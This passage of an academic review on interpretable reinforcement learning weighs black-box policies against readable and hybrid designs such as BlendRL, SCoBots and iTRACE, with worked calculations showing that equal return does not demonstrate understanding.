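Whether a team may then use the network is partly an ethical question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that good evidence of results can justify using a system that nobody can explain. He grants that people expect experts to give reasons. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold, because engineers know the relevant causes well. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood.

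Doctors have also acted on false explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible account of how something works. Patients are harmed if a hospital chooses a simpler model that misses more disease, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice".

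He proposes that regulators approve each black-box system only for specific decisions, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test the system on several datasets, look for situations where it fails, and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of using old records. Hospitals should keep checking it after that.

London himself discusses the hardest case for his view. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate, transparent model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network's prediction was right for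 patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care.

This reply works for a system that only predicts, but a reinforcement-learning agent exists to answer the other question. Its designers want to know what will happen if it changes the treatment. Old records may not reveal the error, because the network predicts well on them. A prospective trial could, but possibly only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. A doctor reading the transparent model can object before anyone is hurt. (That depends on the doctor already knowing that asthma is dangerous. A wrong weight on an unfamiliar blood test might pass unnoticed.)

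The comparison with drugs also has limits. An aspirin tablet has the same ingredients for every patient, whereas a policy computes an action for each state and may do something strange in a state that no trial included. London's demand that developers look for breakdowns addresses this, but developers can't search every state. Another objection is that doctors who use an accurate system may not make equally accurate decisions. If they can't tell when to overrule a recommendation, some of the benefit measured in the laboratory may not reach patients.

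*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all unexplained tools in medicine. This distinction matters for reinforcement learning because the same policy can either control an infusion pump or suggest a dose to a nurse.

London objects to giving up accuracy. If a decision tree and a neural network do equally well in the same trial, he has no reason to call the tree a danger to patients, though his argument doesn't support preferring it either. He therefore disagrees most with Rudin when the readable model is somewhat worse, or when nobody has properly measured the difference.

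### Studying a neural policy after training

Designers who keep the network can still try to find out how it behaves. Saulières sorts methods for doing this by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or the whole policy.

Attribution methods explain a single action by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. Some do this by changing part of the input and observing how the output changes. If a small change in velocity makes a neural MountainCar policy switch from pushing left to pushing right, while a similar change in position has no effect, velocity mattered more for that decision. A person can then predict how the policy will respond to small changes around this state, but learns little about what it does elsewhere in the valley.

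With images, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affected the decision. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) rates the interpretability of such maps as limited because they make neither the inputs nor the decision process transparent. Topin and colleagues cite an argument by Atrey, Clary and Jensen that the conclusions people draw from the maps are highly subjective. If the map highlights the ball in a video game, the agent might be tracking the ball, or it might use the ball only to tell which phase of the game it is in. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when the ball disappears.

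Other methods show people the agent in action. HIGHLIGHTS shows short clips around states where the choice of action greatly affects the return. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, object that these clips may come from unrelated moments, and they prefer to show complete episodes. A well-trained agent tends to look competent in ordinary episodes, so they search for unusual starting positions that bring out other behaviour.

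REACT performs this search with an evolutionary algorithm. It begins with random starting states, runs the policy from each, and scores the resulting paths. It then keeps high-scoring starts, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. One part of the score is

local diversity = different states visited ÷ all states

On a 9-by-9 grid, a direct path between opposite corners visits 17 of the 81 cells and scores 0.21. An agent that wanders through 30 cells scores 0.37, so the search favours starting positions that lead to detours. A second part of the score, global diversity, measures how far a path lies from the nearest other path in the collection. Two parallel paths three columns apart have a distance of 3, which REACT divides by the largest distance on the grid, 11.3, to give 0.27. A duplicate path scores zero. The score also includes how certain the policy was of its actions, but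 it leaves out the reward because the aim is to collect varied paths, whether or not they succeed. Altmann and colleagues keep the collection small because human viewers get tired.

Someone who has watched these episodes can predict roughly what the agent will do from similar starting states, including where it is likely to get stuck. But they don't know why it behaves that way, and they have to guess how far each example generalizes.

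Researchers have also looked for concepts and plans inside networks that play games such as chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They often use a probe, a small model trained to read one specific fact from the network's internal activity. In Sokoban, a probe could be trained to tell at the first move which way the agent will later push each box. If it works on puzzles it was not trained on, an observer can use it to predict moves well in advance, which neither a saliency map nor a collection of old episodes allows. However, researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of, and a probe for box movements gives no information about anything else the network computes.

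All of these accounts could be unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe how the network reaches its decisions. Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies most directly to attribution, and Kohler and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that approximate a black box. The objection applies differently to recorded episodes. A recording shows what the agent did, but viewers may still form a wrong idea of what it does in other situations.

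A probe can also mislead by finding information that is present in the network but plays no part in its decisions. Researchers can check for this by altering the network's internal activity so that the probe reads "left" instead of "right", then seeing whether the agent pushes the box left. If it reliably does, the activity probably influences the decision, at least in the positions tested. This is stronger evidence than a good match between the probe's readings and the agent's moves, though it covers only one part of the computation.

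An engineer who agrees with London can accept incomplete explanations, because testing is what justifies using the network. An explanation is still useful if it suggests what to test next. If a saliency map suggests that a driving agent ignores cyclists, the engineer can add more cyclists to the simulator and count the collisions, and it matters little whether the map was right. This works well where tests are cheap and harmless. In medicine, the same check may require patients, and doctors might have to decide whether to begin a trial based on an unconfirmed explanation.

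## The case for dividing the work between readable and neural parts

A designer who doubts that a readable policy can handle a whole task can still use one for part of it. Hybrid models use readable parts where they suit the task and neural parts elsewhere, and their designers hope to maintain or even increase return. In a platform game, for example, "walk to the ladder" is easy to write as a rule, but it is harder to specify the right moment to punch an attacking monkey. What a person can learn by reading such an agent depends on which parts of the task the network still handles.

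### Rules and a network that share every decision

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) trains logical rules and a neural policy together and mixes their outputs. It uses three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. In Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, shoots sharks and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs towards a captive princess and avoids rolling barrels.

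The agent receives each scene in two forms. The network gets the pixels of the last few frames, and the rules get a list of objects with their positions, which a separate program extracts. These are three of the rules for Kangaroo, with the weights that training gave them:

- Go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as the ladder (0.73).
- Go right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor (0.74).
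- Go left if the player is to the right of a ladder on the same floor (0.72).

Each condition has a truth value between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the values of a rule's conditions, then multiplies the result by the rule's weight. If "same floor" has the value 0.9, "on a ladder" 0.3 and "left of a ladder" 0.8, then, ignoring the weights, going up scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and going right scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which would be 0.39 and 0.61 if these were the only two actions.

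A gate then sets a number β between 0 and 1, and the agent draws its action from the mixture

π(a | s) = β · π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a | s)

If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and the rules give it 0.1, the agent goes left with probability 0.64 when β is 0.9, and 0.22 when β is 0.2.

The network's share of responsibility for a particular move can differ from β. At β = 0.2 the rules have four times the network's weight, but the network contributes 0.14 of the 0.22 probability of going left. When this agent does go left, the network therefore accounts for the move about 64 percent of the time. A viewer who knew only that the rules had more weight would look to them to explain a move that more often comes from the network. A designer can avoid this by letting the part with the larger weight decide alone, an option that Shindo and colleagues mention.

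The gate can also consist of weighted rules. In Kangaroo, a nearby monkey (0.78) or coconut (0.51) favours the network, and an empty surrounding area (0.11) favours the logical rules. The agents reached these game scores:

| Game | DQN (neural) | PPO (neural) | Logical rules alone | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
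| Donkey Kong | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

BlendRL's designers claim more than equal performance, because it beats both neural agents in every game. In Seaquest, surfacing without any divers reduces reward, and the PPO agent learned to shoot sharks without ever refilling its oxygen. The agent with only logical rules used the same rules as BlendRL and did worse than random play, which scores about 216. It had no way to fight, because the researchers deliberately left out rules for punching, shooting or jumping over barrels to test whether BlendRL's network would learn these actions, which it did.

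However, the neural agents received only pixels, while BlendRL also had a list of objects and a ready-made strategy for reaching ladders and divers. A network with the same list might have closed part of the gap. The BlendRL paper also lists changes to two of the games, such as repeating the first stage and, in Kangaroo, removing the falling coconuts. If the agents in the table played these versions, their scores are not strictly comparable with the human scores.

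A second experiment is stronger evidence for the rules. Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong, which should make the games easier. The PPO agents scored nothing in any of the three. BlendRL had average returns of 187 in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong, because its rules for finding ladders and divers still applied.

Sometimes the rules and sometimes the neural network had more influence on BlendRL's actions during the 1,000 steps that Shindo and colleagues plotted for Kangaroo and for Seaquest. In Seaquest, the rules had more influence most of the time early in training, when the agent met few enemies. As the agent played better, more enemies appeared and the network was more often the stronger influence. Shindo and colleagues give no percentages, so it is hard to say how much of the finished agent's play comes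 from the rules.

Training also pushes the agent to use both parts. It includes a small bonus,

R = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

which is 0.33 at β = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at β = 0.5. The bonus keeps the agent from switching one part off, but it is largest exactly where neither part is clearly in charge. This is a case where a training aid and readability pull in different directions.

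The readable gate helped performance. When the researchers replaced it with a neural one, the average return fell from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest. These returns are on a smaller scale than the game scores above. The neural gate tended to rely on a single part.

### What a reader learns from BlendRL

The gate shows something useful that the score doesn't. In the Seaquest gate that Shindo and colleagues print, a nearby enemy favours the network with a weight of 0.98, while low oxygen favours the rules with a weight of 0.02. An agent that is low on oxygen and near an enemy will therefore leave the decision mostly to the network, even though the instruction to surface is in the rules. The network may have learned to surface by itself, but a tester now knows to try this situation first.

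Shindo and colleagues wrote the strategy in English, in sentences such as "If a monkey or coconut is close by, use the neural agent." The language model GPT-4o then translated the sentences into logic. It succeeded in all ten attempts for each game when its instructions included five example rules, and in none when they included no examples. Training only adjusted the weights, so the rules mostly show what the researchers told the agent to do rather than what it discovered.

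The names in the rules can also mislead. GPT-4o wrote the functions that compute the truth values, and the appendix includes some of them. The function for "close by" rises with the distance between the player and an object, from 0.5 when they touch to almost 1 when they are far apart, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. The function for "all six divers collected" gives 0.54 when the submarine has none. The code that the researchers ran may differ from these excerpts, but nobody could find such an error by reading the rules, which look sensible.

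The neural policy remains opaque, and it leads when the player has to dodge, punch or shoot. Shindo and colleagues accept that it is less interpretable, but argue that it lets the agent handle situations for which nobody has supplied suitable concepts. The importance maps they compute for it are noisy, but highlight objects such as a nearby monkey when the neural policy leads. These maps are post-hoc explanations, so they are open to the same doubts as other attribution methods.

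### A readable policy trained with a neural value function

An alternative is to use the network only during training. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) do this in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* for simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the forces on their joints. The policy is readable, and the network only estimates the value function that guides its training. Akrour and colleagues chose this division because a good policy is usually simpler than its value function.

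The policy is a short list of "experts". Each one pairs a prototype, which is a particular state of the robot, with an action. The robot compares its current state s with every prototype s_k and averages their actions a_k, giving more weight to closer prototypes:

w_k = c_k · exp(−τ · distance(s, s_k)²)

action = (w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_K + 1)

Training adjusts c_k, the general importance of each prototype. The fixed number τ controls how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The extra 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero.

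Suppose a robot has one joint and two prototypes, with actions +1 and −1, plus a default action of 0 with a weight of 1. If the prototypes' weights in the current state are 3 and 1, the action is (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the robot moves far from both prototypes and their weights drop to 0.03 and 0.01, the action is only about 0.02, and the default accounts for 96 percent of the total weight. An observer can therefore tell when the robot is in an unfamiliar state, which an ordinary neural policy doesn't reveal.

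Every prototype must be a state that the robot has visited. This makes training harder, because the algorithm can't adjust a prototype in small steps. It therefore alternates between improving the actions and weights in small steps and trying recently recorded states as replacements for some prototypes. It favours sets of prototypes in which each state the robot visits is close to just one prototype, and rejects any replacement that would change the robot's behaviour too much at once.

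Akrour and colleagues compared their policy with two related neural methods, PPO and TRPO, on seven tasks. With the largest number of prototypes they tried (20 or 40, depending on the task), their policy beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. When it had few enough prototypes to be much easier to inspect, both neural methods beat it on all seven. They conclude that interpretability means giving up "a bit of performance", although they describe the performance as matching in the abstract. The loss also varies by task. A four-legged robot learned to walk with ten prototypes and 378 adjustable numbers, compared with 6,544 in the neural policy. A two-legged robot learned only to keep its balance, not to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

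To inspect a policy, the researchers put the robot into each prototype state, applied the matching action for five time steps and watched the animation. For a one-legged hopping robot, three of the ten prototypes accounted for most of the hopping. One pushed the robot off the ground, another turned the ankle so that the foot was parallel to the floor, and the third handled the landing. Together they gave the researchers a good idea of how the robot hops. This account is much more useful than the weights of a linear rule would be, but only its designers judged it. They also had to pick the important prototypes by hand, since robots that started training with only three or four prototypes never learned to walk or hop.

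Akrour and colleagues' most informative experiment dropped the requirement that prototypes be real states. The policy kept the same formula, and the algorithm could now adjust the prototypes in small steps, like any other parameter. With an added incentive to explore, at least one of the two standard training methods achieved a higher return than the original version on each of the four walking and hopping tasks. But the prototypes turned into impossible poses, with limbs passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate them to how the robot moved. The new policies were much harder to understand than the old ones, despite having the same structure.

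The value function stays opaque here, so a person can see which movements the robot combines but not why training favoured them. This matters less than an opaque part in the running agent would, because the prototypes and weights fully determine what the robot does. The distance formula is a more serious limit. The four-legged robot's state has 28 numbers, and a person can't easily judge which of ten poses is closest in 28 dimensions. Two camera images that mean the same thing may differ in almost every pixel. Akrour and colleagues leave finding a better distance measure that is still interpretable to future work.

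### Choosing the type of action first

In *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022) split each decision into two steps. Their agent plays text games in which it has to find ingredients, prepare them according to a recipe and cook a meal. It receives the state as a graph of simple facts, such as "potato needs sliced" or "potato in player" (the player is holding it). The possible actions are short sentences such as "slice potato with knife".

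A neural network first reads the whole graph and picks a type of action, such as "take", "cut" or "cook". A readable rule then chooses only among actions of that type by counting the facts that support each one.

The researchers find the supporting facts by looking at recorded games of a trained neural agent, the teacher. For each type of action, they score every kind of fact:

importance = share of states with this type of action that contain the fact × log(1 ÷ share of all states that contain it)

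A fact scores highly if it is usually present when the teacher takes that type of action and rare otherwise. If it appears in 95 percent of the "cut" states but only 20 percent of all states, its score is 0.95 × log 5, or about 1.5. A fact that is always present scores zero, because log 1 is zero. Facts that score above a threshold become part of the rule. For "cut" actions, the method found four such facts: the player holds the object, the object needs this kind of cut, it is part of the recipe, and it is still uncut.

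Suppose the player is holding an uncut potato and the recipe calls for sliced potato. "Slice potato with knife" gets four points and "dice potato with knife" gets three, so the agent slices, and anyone can check this choice by counting the points.

Mu and colleagues tested the hybrid agent at four levels of difficulty, with 20 training games and 20 unseen games at each. On the training games, it matched its teacher at the first three levels but scored 65.5 to the teacher's 100 at the hardest. On unseen games, the hybrid scored 100 at each of the first two levels, while the teacher scored 83.8 and 68. At the third level, the hybrid scored 51.7 and the teacher 50, practically a tie with so few games. At the hardest level, the hybrid scored 49.7, compared with 23.6 for an earlier published neural agent. Whether the hybrid is better or worse than its teacher therefore depends on the games used.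 Unseen games usually matter more, since an agent that can only repeat games it has solved has little use.

The rules seem to be responsible for much of this advantage. When the researchers replaced them with a second network at the easiest level, the agent still scored 100 on the training games but only 70 on unseen ones. The rules also helped with noisy input. At the hardest level, adding 20 percent of random false facts cut the teacher's score from 100 to 38 and left the hybrid almost unchanged at 64. (Deleting true facts hurt the hybrid more, as one would expect of a method that counts them.)

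The network's choice of action type remains unexplained. Mu and colleagues reply that they rely on the rules for interpretability, so they didn't expect the network to be very interpretable. They also argue that choosing among a few types is simpler than choosing among all the actions, so the network is more likely to choose correctly in a new game.

The reply is reasonable for performance, but the division leaves much of the agent's behavior unexplained, because much of the difficulty in a cooking game is getting the steps in the right order. If the agent fries a potato before slicing it, the rule for "cook" can show that frying was the best-supported cooking action, but not why the agent was cooking at that point. With 28 possible actions, about the average at the hardest level, the network might eliminate 24 before the rule compares the last four. The supporting facts could also make a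 bad decision look justified. A list such as "the player holds the potato, and the recipe needs it fried" looks like a complete reason to fry the potato now, but it only explains why the agent fried the potato rather than the carrot.

### Neural perception with named concepts

When a decision tree uses unnamed neural features, a reader sees tests on "feature 7" and can't tell what they mean. Some designers therefore make the network output quantities that people have names for, such as the height of a ball in a video game. In this design, called a concept bottleneck, the network turns the image into a short list of named concepts, and a readable part chooses the action from that list alone.

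SCoBots (Delfosse et al., 2024) are agents of this kind for Atari games. In Shindo and colleagues' comparison, they show no consistent advantage or disadvantage against the neural agents, PPO and DQN. They scored 4,050 in Kangaroo, more than either neural agent, and 2,411 in Seaquest, between the two. In Donkey Kong they scored 427, while PPO scored 2,080.

The work on SCoBots also exposed a fault in ordinary neural agents. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. According to Shindo and colleagues, the SCoBots researchers found that deep agents tend to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its position is normally a good clue, and an agent can win by using it. The problem doesn't show in the agent's score until someone changes the game slightly and the shortcut stops working.

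In an agent with a concept bottleneck, a person can find this kind of shortcut by reading the decision, which would contain a test on the opponent's paddle where one would expect a test on the ball. The designer could then delete the paddle from the list of concepts and retrain the agent. There is no simple way to do this in a network that works directly from pixels. Of all the evidence for hybrids, this comes closest to showing what readability adds beyond performance, because two Pong agents with the same score could differ in whether a person can find and remove the shortcut this way.

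Somebody has to choose the concepts, however, and build a detector for each. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system called iTRACE that automates most of this work with models that handle both images and text:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of the task and some sample images, and lists the features that a decision requires. For a skiing game, it chose the positions of the next gate's poles, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's sideways speed.
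2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that computes these features, after another model has divided the image into segments.
3. Since this code is about 20,000 times too slow for training, a small neural network learns to reproduce its output directly from the images.
4. A decision tree learns by PPO to choose actions from the features. Each leaf contains a linear rule that uses only a few of them.

In the skiing game, a grid world and a simple driving simulator, iTRACE performed close to a neural policy that used the raw images and better than one that used the same named features. The trees are easy to follow in simple situations. In the grid world, for example, the agent has to reach a red ball. Under one tree, the agent moves forward when the ball is visible ahead and turns left to search when it isn't.

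The weakness of this approach is that the feature names may be wrong. The small network reproduced most yes-or-no features with over 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers measured this against the output of the generated code, not against what was in the image. They selected the code by discarding programs that crashed or always gave the same output, then taking the most common result among 50 attempts. In some sample images from the skiing game, the labelling step mistook noise for the skier. The final code still worked well enough for the agent to ski, but "skier's position" may be wrong in some frames, and the tree would look just as clear in those frames.

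iTRACE didn't evaluate interpretability directly. It cites earlier work that treats good performance as a sign of meaningful features, and a study in which people used similar trees. Performance is weak support here because a feature can be just as useful to the agent when its name is wrong.

Perception stays opaque in both systems, but defenders of named concepts can reply that a person doesn't need to understand how the network finds the ball. Anyone can look at the screen and compare the ball's real position with the reported one. This check works for visible objects, but it would be harder for a concept such as "the other driver is about to brake", because people may disagree about whether it is true.

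### How much of an episode people can read

Designers of hybrids often call them partly transparent. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, turn this into a number for supervised learning, where a model classifies separate cases. Their hybrids send each case either to a readable model or to a black box, never to both. One example predicts a positive result for men aged 18 to 22 and for anyone with more than three prior crimes, and passes everyone else to the black box. They define

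transparency = cases that the readable part handles ÷ all cases

Ferry and colleagues think that this changes the debate over whether readable models must perform worse, because for each system a designer can increase the share of cases the readable part decides and measure how accuracy changes. Their method, HybridCORELS, extends the rule-list algorithm that Rudin used for the COMPAS data. It lets the user set a minimum share, which earlier methods could not guarantee. With one of those methods, runs that differed only in their random numbers produced very different shares. Ferry and colleagues report that HybridCORELS can perform as well as a black box, or better, while being partly transparent. Using a simple model for the easy cases can improve performance because it is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data.

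They also show that performance can't determine the share of inputs the readable part handles. In one illustration, four hybrids give the same output for every possible input, but their readable parts cover different regions of the input space. A user could not tell them apart by comparing accuracy or even individual outputs.

Applying the definition strictly to reinforcement learning, by counting only decisions in which no network takes part, gives these results:

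| Design | What the network does in the running agent | Share of decisions without a network |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules mixed with a neural policy | contributes to every action | none, unless the gate picks one part outright |
| Prototypes with a neural value function | nothing | all |
| Two-step policy for text games | picks the type of action | none |
| Named concepts | extracts the concepts from the image | none, or all if one takes the concepts as given |

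The strict count understates how transparent the text-game agent is, since half of every decision is open to inspection. But it does show that "partly transparent" can mean either that some of an agent's decisions are fully readable or that every decision is half readable.

Even when a high share of steps is readable, a person may be able to follow few episodes from start to finish, because opaque steps add up over an episode, as disagreements between a policy and its copy do. If the steps are independent, a share of 0.99 leaves about 37 percent of 100-step episodes readable throughout, and a share of 0.8 leaves about 2 in 10 billion. The 1,000 steps that Shindo and colleagues plotted covered one to three episodes, so their episodes last over 300 steps on average. At that length, a share of 0.99 leaves about 4 percent of episodes readable throughout.

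The steps are not independent, which can make whole episodes easier to follow. In BlendRL the network mostly controls the agent when enemies are near, so its steps come in clusters. An agent could reach a share of 0.8 readable steps by playing 80 of 100 episodes entirely by rules and the other 20 entirely by network, and a person could then follow those 80 episodes in full. A designer should report the share of fully readable episodes as well as the share of readable steps.

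A single opaque step also affects the steps after it. Suppose the network makes a kangaroo jump to a lower platform to avoid a coconut, and a rule then makes it walk to the nearest ladder. The rule explains the walk, but the whole route depends on a jump that nobody can explain. Ferry and colleagues don't face this problem, because classifying one case doesn't affect which case comes next.

Some steps also matter more than others. BlendRL's gate is meant to use the rules in quiet moments and the network in dangerous ones, so an agent could spend 95 percent of its steps walking to ladders by rule and still depend on the network to survive the other 5 percent. Someone checking whether the agent is safe would care most about that 5 percent. Weighting each step by how much the choice of action affects the return would probably lower such an agent's readable share considerably.

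Defenders of hybrids can answer that the division is useful even if nobody reads a whole episode. Ferry and colleagues point out that giving the readable part a larger share means people can understand, and possibly certify, more of the predictions. If the gate is readable too, testers know in advance which states will go to the network and can concentrate on those. But this only works if the gate's conditions mean what their names suggest. If the value of a condition called "close by" rose with distance, testers would concentrate on the wrong states.

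## The case that equal return is not evidence of understanding

Replacing every name in BlendRL's rules with a random string, so that "close by" became "xq7", would not change the agent's moves or score, but hardly anyone could then read the rules. Return depends only on rewards, so critics of interpretability claims hold that understanding must be tested separately.

### Interpretability as a claim about people

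Lipton notes that the usual measures of a predictive model need only its predictions and the correct answers, so researchers can compute them for any model, readable or not. People who have these scores and still ask for an interpretable model must therefore want something the scores don't measure. For example, a company might want its hiring algorithm to be lawful and ethical as well as productive, but it can't easily turn law and ethics into a number to optimize. Lipton adds that if trust only meant confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would already deserve it, and interpretability would serve no purpose.

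Designers of a reinforcement learning system have to express its goal as a numerical reward, which can leave out part of what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. One of their examples is a clinical system that controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. More testing would give a more precise estimate of how well the system controls cholesterol, but it wouldn't add adherence to the objective. Two such systems could earn equal return in a simulator that assumes every patient takes every pill, even if real patients would abandon the treatment that one of them recommends. Equal return shows only that two policies do equally well on the part of the goal included in the reward, and people often want to read a policy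 because of the parts left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think that nobody needs an explanation where errors do little harm, or where long use has already shown that a system works. One of their examples is machines that sort mail by postal code.

They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". A claim that a model is interpretable should therefore state who that human is and what they have to do. A doctor may have a minute to check one decision, while a safety engineer may have a week to look for faults in the whole policy. A tree like the one for a maze with 100 obstacles might be good enough for the doctor but useless to the engineer.

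Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to test such a claim:

- Real users do their real task with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Other people do a simpler task. They might predict the model's output for a given input, or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.
- Researchers measure a proxy, such as the size of a tree. This makes most sense after someone has checked with people that the proxy tracks understanding.

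An answer in the prediction task is correct if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. Everyone could score 100 percent on a MountainCar policy that always pushes left, although the car would never reach the flag. People can understand or fail to understand a policy regardless of how well it performs.

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that the "claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". They compare a mismatch to a paper that is about reliability but reports only accuracy. Researchers often avoid the issue by relying on the type of model. Saulières, for example, calls a policy inherently understandable if it is "interpretable by its form". This definition is adequate for sorting 250 papers, but it does not account for Lipton's point about deep trees.

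The choice of proxy for interpretability can change which form of policy ranks best. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that trees look more interpretable than neural networks when the proxy is the time it takes to compute an action, but that a network can look more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when the proxy is the size of the whole policy.

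Trying to match a black-box model's performance can also make a simpler model less readable. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform about as well as deep networks, which can work from raw data. Each weight then applies to a quantity that means little to a reader, so the improved model may be harder to understand than the weaker original.

### Ties in return, values and actions

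In a five-by-five grid, an agent has to reach the top right corner and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In the top row and the right-hand column, only one move brings the agent closer. In the other 16 cells, going right and going up are equally good. One optimal policy goes right until it reaches the last column and then goes up. Another goes up until it reaches the top row and then goes right. The two policies have the same return from every cell, but they choose the same action in only 8 of the 24 cells outside the goal, an action agreement of 33 percent.

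With two good moves in each of 16 cells, there are 2^16 = 65,536 optimal policies that always make the same move in the same cell. Only two of them are trees with a single test on the row or column. Many of the others switch between right and up without any pattern, so a person would have to memorize them cell by cell. All 65,536 have the same return and the same value functions, so knowing only that a policy is optimal gives no reason to think it is one of the two simple ones.

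Similar values don't guarantee similar returns either. An equal error in every Q changes no action, but even small errors can be costly if they differ between actions. Suppose that Q* is the correct Q for optimal behaviour, that a tree estimates every Q* to within e, and that the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If it picks a when b was best, then

Q*(s, a) ≥ estimate for a − e ≥ estimate for b − e ≥ Q*(s, b) − 2e

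So the choice costs at most 2e, provided that the agent acts optimally from then on. But it uses the same tree at the next step, where it may lose another 2e, discounted by γ. The total loss is at most

2e + 2eγ + 2eγ² + … = 2e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 20.

A simple task reaches this limit. A machine runs forever and uses either mode A or mode B at each step. Mode A gives a reward of 1 and mode B gives 0.8, so with a discount factor of 0.99, always using A gives a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

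| Mode | Correct Q | Tree's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99.9 |
| B | 99.8 | 99.9 |

If the agent breaks the tie in favour of B, it uses B at every step and earns 80. Its estimates are correct to about a tenth of a percent, but it loses a fifth of the return. Most errors will reduce the return by less, since they won't all favour the wrong action.

The example also shows how a readable value function can mislead. A person who saw 99.9 for both modes would conclude that the choice hardly matters. That is nearly true of a single mistake, which reduces the return by 0.2, but not of a policy that repeats the mistake forever.

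### A hazard that testing misses

Now suppose that two driving policies behave identically except in one state, which occurs in 1 episode in 1,000. One policy brakes there, and the other doesn't and loses 100. Their expected returns differ by only 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. Kohler and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes when they compared performance. The chance that 100 episodes never include the hazard is

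0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The dangerous policy would therefore pass the test about nine times in ten with no sign of trouble. Even a test of 1,000 episodes would miss the hazard 37 percent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing average returns is even less efficient. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, researchers would need more than 80,000 independent episodes per policy before a difference of 0.1 exceeded twice its standard error. Measuring action agreement doesn't reveal the problem either, because with 200 steps per episode, the policies choose the same action 99.9995 percent of the time.

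Someone reading a small tree might notice the missing brake without running any episodes. Average return doesn't reflect this advantage of readable policies. But, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, the reader has to know about the danger already, and the tree may contain no test for it. Kohler and colleagues trained their imitations on up to 100,000 recorded steps. Here that would be 500 episodes, and about 61 percent of recordings of that length would not include the hazard. A tree trained on one of these would treat the dangerous state like the ordinary states that share its leaf.

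Engineers can also have a computer search for hazards. For LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Kohler and colleagues suggest asking whether the policy would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. The search covers states that no test episode has visited. However, they consider designing questions that cover every risk an open problem, and they used random questions in their own experiment. They also ran these searches on neural networks, so the method doesn't require a policy that people can read. The search takes much longer for larger networks.

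### When the environment changes

Researchers can expose hidden differences more cheaply by changing the task and running the trained agents without further training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, examined claims that programs cope better with such changes than neural policies do. In the Karel grid world, the agents had trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and then had to solve the same tasks on grids of 100 by 100. These are average returns on the small and the large grids, where 1 is a perfect score:

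| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network that sees nearby cells and its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

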